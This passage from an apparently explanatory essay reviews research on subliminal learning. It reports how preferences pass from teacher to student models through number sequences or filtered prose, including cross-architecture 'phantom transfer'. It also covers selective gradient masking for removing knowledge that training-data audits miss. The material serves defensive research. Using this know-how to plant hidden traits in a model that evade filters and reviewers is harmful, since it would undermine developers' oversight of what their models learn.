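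In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did get transfer with full fine-tuning in a small model, Pythia-160M. They also tested pairs of models that shared less. The table counts students that were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
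|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the lower shares are well above chance, so shared starting weights seem to strengthen the effect but not to be necessary for it. However, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between two larger models, Qwen and OLMo. It counted animals in sampled answers, a method that may miss the small changes in probability that Tang and colleagues measured.

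#### What this implies for pretraining

All these language-model experiments fine-tuned student models that had already learned about animals from human text. None trained a model from random weights on generated data, as the developer of a domain-restricted model would.

If Nief and colleagues are right, the developer has little to worry about, because pretraining changes all the weights. The results of Feng and colleagues are less reassuring. Pretraining also uses far more unique data than any of these experiments, and more unique data made transfer stronger. But a new model with its own random weights starts from different weights than the teacher did, and Tang and colleagues mostly found small gains in that case. I suspect the effect would be weak, but it would be better to test this than to assume it.

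To test this, researchers would train two small models from the same random weights, one on numbers from a teacher with a preference and one on numbers from a neutral teacher. Since this training data wouldn't include the word "cat", the researchers would then train both models briefly on the same text about animals and compare their answers.

Until someone does this, the choice of generator is the best protection. A physics simulator or a chess engine that learned only from self-play has no opinions about people to pass on, while a language model may have many. The developer should also avoid generating data with an earlier version of the model being trained, since the two would share starting weights.

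Prose may be a riskier carrier of hidden preferences than numbers. Feng and colleagues describe "phantom transfer", in which a teacher model with a preference answers ordinary instructions and filters remove every answer that refers to the preference's subject. Student models still pick up the preference, even when they come from a different base model. Later work found that human readers and language models could often identify subtle traces of the preference in the text. Readers have less to notice in number sequences, and scrambling the numbers may not prevent transfer. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only each number's frequency, and 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia remained.

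### Training methods that tolerate missed labels

Of the five choices, only dropping a stratum reliably removes content the audit missed. Another approach is to change the training so that the model retains less of that content. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced one such method, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved it under the name selective gradient masking.

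The developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved part. When the model trains on text known to be clean, the reserved part is off, so the model learns to work without it. Unlabelled text trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Removing the reserved part of the model can also remove what the model learned from passages the audit missed. The reserved part already specialises in similar text, so training on unlabelled passages about the subject mostly changes that part too.

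Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After they zeroed the reserved part, the 64-million-parameter model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio leakage:

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

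With ordinary filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. With masking, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even when up to 40 per cent of the Spanish text was unlabelled, though it was higher in smaller models.

A more realistic test used labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. When performance on other subjects was equal, masking left the model worse at biology than filtering did, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. Masking reduced the model's general knowledge as much as losing about 5 per cent of the training compute would, and its knowledge of those three neighbouring subjects as much as losing 38 per cent would.

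These models are tiny by current standards, and the team measured only how well the models predicted text. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) builds on the method, tests models of up to 5 billion parameters, and covers subjects such as virology and nuclear physics.

A corpus audit poses a harder problem than the Spanish stories because the data it misses tends to differ from the data it finds. Much of the missed data is in tables or encoded text, whereas the unlabelled stories were much like the labelled ones. Nobody seems to have tested whether a part of the network trained on English letters would also absorb patient records or base64 strings.

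The method is also a poor fit for chess. If the developer labels all human games as unwanted, zeroing the reserved part will probably remove much of the model's chess ability along with information about the players. General knowledge about people may be just as hard to separate from the rest of the text.

Masking also conflicts with deletion, because the reserved part of the model needs labelled training examples. The developer has to keep many of the examples the audit found and deliberately train on them, so the model contains information about people until someone zeroes the reserved weights. A developer who wants a model that never learned about people therefore can't use masking.
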